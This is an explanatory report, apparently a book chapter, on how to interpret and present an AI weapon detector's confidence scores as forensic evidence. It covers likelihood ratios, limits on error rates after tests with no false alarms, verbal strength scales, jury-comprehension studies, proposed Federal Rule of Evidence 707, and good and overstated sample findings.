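Suppose investigators send unarmed volunteers past the school's detector 300 times and it raises no false alarms. Dividing the hit rate by a false-alarm rate of zero would give an infinite likelihood ratio, which 300 passes cannot support. If the true false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* independent passes is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

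$$(1-f)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

With a hit rate of 0.9, the ratio for an alarm is then 0.9/0.01, or 90. The true ratio may be much higher, but this test gives nobody grounds for claiming so. The table applies the same reasoning to other results:

| Unarmed passes | False alarms | Ratio from the raw counts | Highest false-alarm rate left open | Ratio the test supports |
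|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | Infinite | 1% | 90 |
| 300 | 1 | 270 | 1.6% | 57 |
| 300 | 3 | 90 | 2.6% | 35 |
| 3,000 | 0 | Infinite | 0.1% | 900 |
| 30,000 | 0 | Infinite | 0.01% | 9,000 |

To claim a ratio of 10,000, a vendor would need about 33,000 passes without a false alarm. The hit rate adds much less uncertainty than the false alarm rate. If 270 of 300 armed volunteers set off the alarm, the true hit rate is probably at least 87%, which would lower the supported ratio only from 90 to 87.

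These limits again assume independent passes. If the 300 passes involved only ten umbrella designs, carried 30 times each, a quarter of all umbrella designs could still set off the alarm. A finding should therefore give the number of different objects and people as well as the number of passes.

A perfect record can sound better than it is. Lund and Iyer suggest that jurors who know nothing about a method of analysing glass could still understand that experts using it made no mistakes in 100 blind tests. They probably could, but some would conclude that the experts never make mistakes, even though the result is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%. The expert should give this upper limit along with the number of mistakes and tests.

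### Putting a ratio into words

Many experts report in words, because they lack the data for a precise figure or think that readers will find words easier. The guideline that ENFSI published in 2015 gives an example of a scale for translating ratios:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first hypothesis over the alternative |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 to 10 | Weak |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
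| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong |

A score of 0.95 from the school's detector would give "moderate" support for a weapon if half the people in the calibration set were armed, and "moderately strong" support if a tenth were. These labels lose information, since likelihood ratios of 11,000 and 900,000 both count as "very strong". They also cannot be used to update prior odds because, as *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* observes, odds cannot be multiplied by a phrase.

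The main danger of a phrase like "strong evidence" is that readers take it as a conclusion about the case. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* gives the example of a gun that police found by searching a list of 100,000, any of which could have fired the shot. A likelihood ratio of 10,000 is on the border between "strong" and "very strong" on the European scale, but the posterior odds are only about 1 to 10, so the gun probably didn't fire the shot. Experts who use such a phrase should put the number and both hypotheses next to it.

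### What lay people make of the figures

Experiments suggest that people often misread both verbal and numerical descriptions of how strong evidence is. Kristy Martire and colleagues (2013) gave 494 people a summary of a theft trial in which an expert described evidence of low, moderate or high strength, either in words or as a ratio, and then ran a second experiment with 411 people. Participants changed their minds far less than Bayes' rule required. Some who read that the evidence gave weak support for guilt became less convinced of it, perhaps because they had expected something stronger. This happened most when the expert used words. A finding of "weak support" may therefore make some readers doubt the conclusion it supports.

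The best way to report a score may also depend on the kind of evidence. William Thompson and Eryn Newman (2015) tested 541 people recruited online. Participants' verdicts reflected the strength of DNA evidence whether the expert gave a likelihood ratio, its verbal equivalent or the chance that a random person would match. Their verdicts reflected the strength of shoeprint evidence only when the expert gave the chance of a random match. Many participants also committed fallacies, including the prosecutor's fallacy.

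Learning an error rate can correct people's assumptions about evidence. Brandon Garrett, William Crozier and Rebecca Grady (2020) gave 897 people written testimony about a fingerprint or voice comparison. Learning the error rate made people less likely to convict on fingerprint evidence, but made no difference for voice comparison, which they already distrusted. An error rate for an AI system might likewise have the most effect on people who assume software is nearly infallible.

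Showing people an AI's confidence scores seems to affect how much they rely on the system more than how often they are right. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict, with a model's help, whether someone's income exceeded $50,000. Seeing the model's confidence helped participants judge when to trust it, but did not significantly improve their final predictions. The participants and the model tended to find the same cases difficult, so people had little to add when the model was unsure.

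A label can also change how people see the evidence. John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin (2020) asked nearly 400 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces looked. The ratings shifted when a label said whether the faces had already been judged a match, and it made no difference whether that judgment supposedly came from a person or a computer. A juror who hears "93% match" before seeing the photographs may be affected in the same way, so it would be safer to show the photographs first.

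Most of these participants read short summaries, without cross-examination or other jurors to argue with, so real juries may do better or worse. The experiments also don't show whether people understand raw test results better than ratios. Until that is known, a report can give both, for instance "30 of 500 passes with a pistol and 25 of 500 with an umbrella, a ratio of 1.2".

### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

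A prosecutor in a US federal court might offer the log entry "weapon, 0.90" without calling an expert to explain it. In 2025, the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules approved a draft rule for such cases for public comment. Under proposed Rule 707, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's standard for expert testimony if that standard would apply to a human witness who gave the same evidence. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

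Rule 702 requires the party offering the testimony to show that it more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. For the school's log entry, the last condition would raise the question of whether anyone had tested the detector at that entrance at night.

The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its May 2026 agenda (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Some lawyers thought the rule was unnecessary because judges could already apply Rule 702 to a machine's conclusions. Others feared it would encourage parties to do without experts, leaving nobody to cross-examine about the training data or the threshold. Critics also found the boundary between a simple instrument and a complex system unclear. A reliability test is also of limited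 use to defendants who cannot examine the software, and the draft did not give them access.

The second objection is the most serious for confidence scores. A judge might find a detector reliable in general and admit the score alone, with no witness to explain that 0.90 does not mean a 90% chance of a weapon. The opposing side could call its own expert, but many defendants cannot afford one.

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the proposal. Any later version would need approval from the judiciary's Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress could still block it.

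Existing rules apply in the meantime. An expert who interprets a score must satisfy Rule 702. A party that offers the log by itself must authenticate it under Rule 901, for example with evidence that the system produces accurate results. A judge can exclude a score under Rule 403 if the danger that it will mislead the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. State courts apply their own rules, many of which are similar.

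Criminal defendants also have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) that prosecutors cannot introduce a testimonial forensic report through an expert who took no part in making it. Courts have generally not treated a machine's raw output as a statement by a witness, so the decision may not exclude the logged score of 0.90. It could exclude a vendor's written report on what the score means, unless someone who worked on the report testifies.

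### A specimen finding

The example below uses the test described earlier for a rainy night at the school, when the dispute was between a pistol and a folding umbrella. An investigator could report:

> At 8:40 p.m., the detector gave the image of the student a score of 0.90. We considered whether this score helps to decide if the student was carrying a pistol or a folded umbrella. The investigators ran the same version of the detector at the same entrance on rainy nights. Scores from 0.85 to 0.95 occurred in 30 of 500 passes with a pistol (6%) and 25 of 500 passes with an umbrella (5%), so a score in this range is about 1.2 times as probable with a pistol as with an umbrella. Given the number of passes, the data are compatible with ratios from about 0.7 to 2.0. The score therefore does not help to decide between the two accounts. It is also not the probability that the student had a pistol,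 which depends on the other evidence. The test covered only pistols and umbrellas. The volunteers carried the pistols openly, so the result may not apply to somebody trying to hide one. The appendix lists every pass, object and score.

An overstated version would be much shorter:

> The detector identified a pistol with 90% confidence. In testing, the system was more than 99% accurate.

The word "identified" rules out the umbrella without evidence, and most readers would take the 90% as the chance that the student had a pistol. Hair examiners made the same errors on the witness stand. The accuracy figure may be true but useless, because at a door where one entry in 10,000 involves a weapon, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate.

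A cautious investigator might go too far the other way:

> The detector's output is consistent with a pistol, but other explanations cannot be excluded.

This is true, but it would be just as true if the ratio were 400, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the score matters. Some readers will assume that an expert would not have mentioned a pistol without good reason.

*Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* notes that a ratio does not change with how common each kind of case is, so the specimen gives a ratio instead of the share of alerts that turn out to be right. The specimen also includes a plain explanation of what a ratio of 1.2 means, so that a reader who skips the arithmetic is not misled.

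The same format would work if no umbrella pass had scored between 0.85 and 0.95. The finding should then be that the score is at least about 10 times as probable with a pistol as with an umbrella, and that 500 umbrella passes are too few to support a higher ratio.
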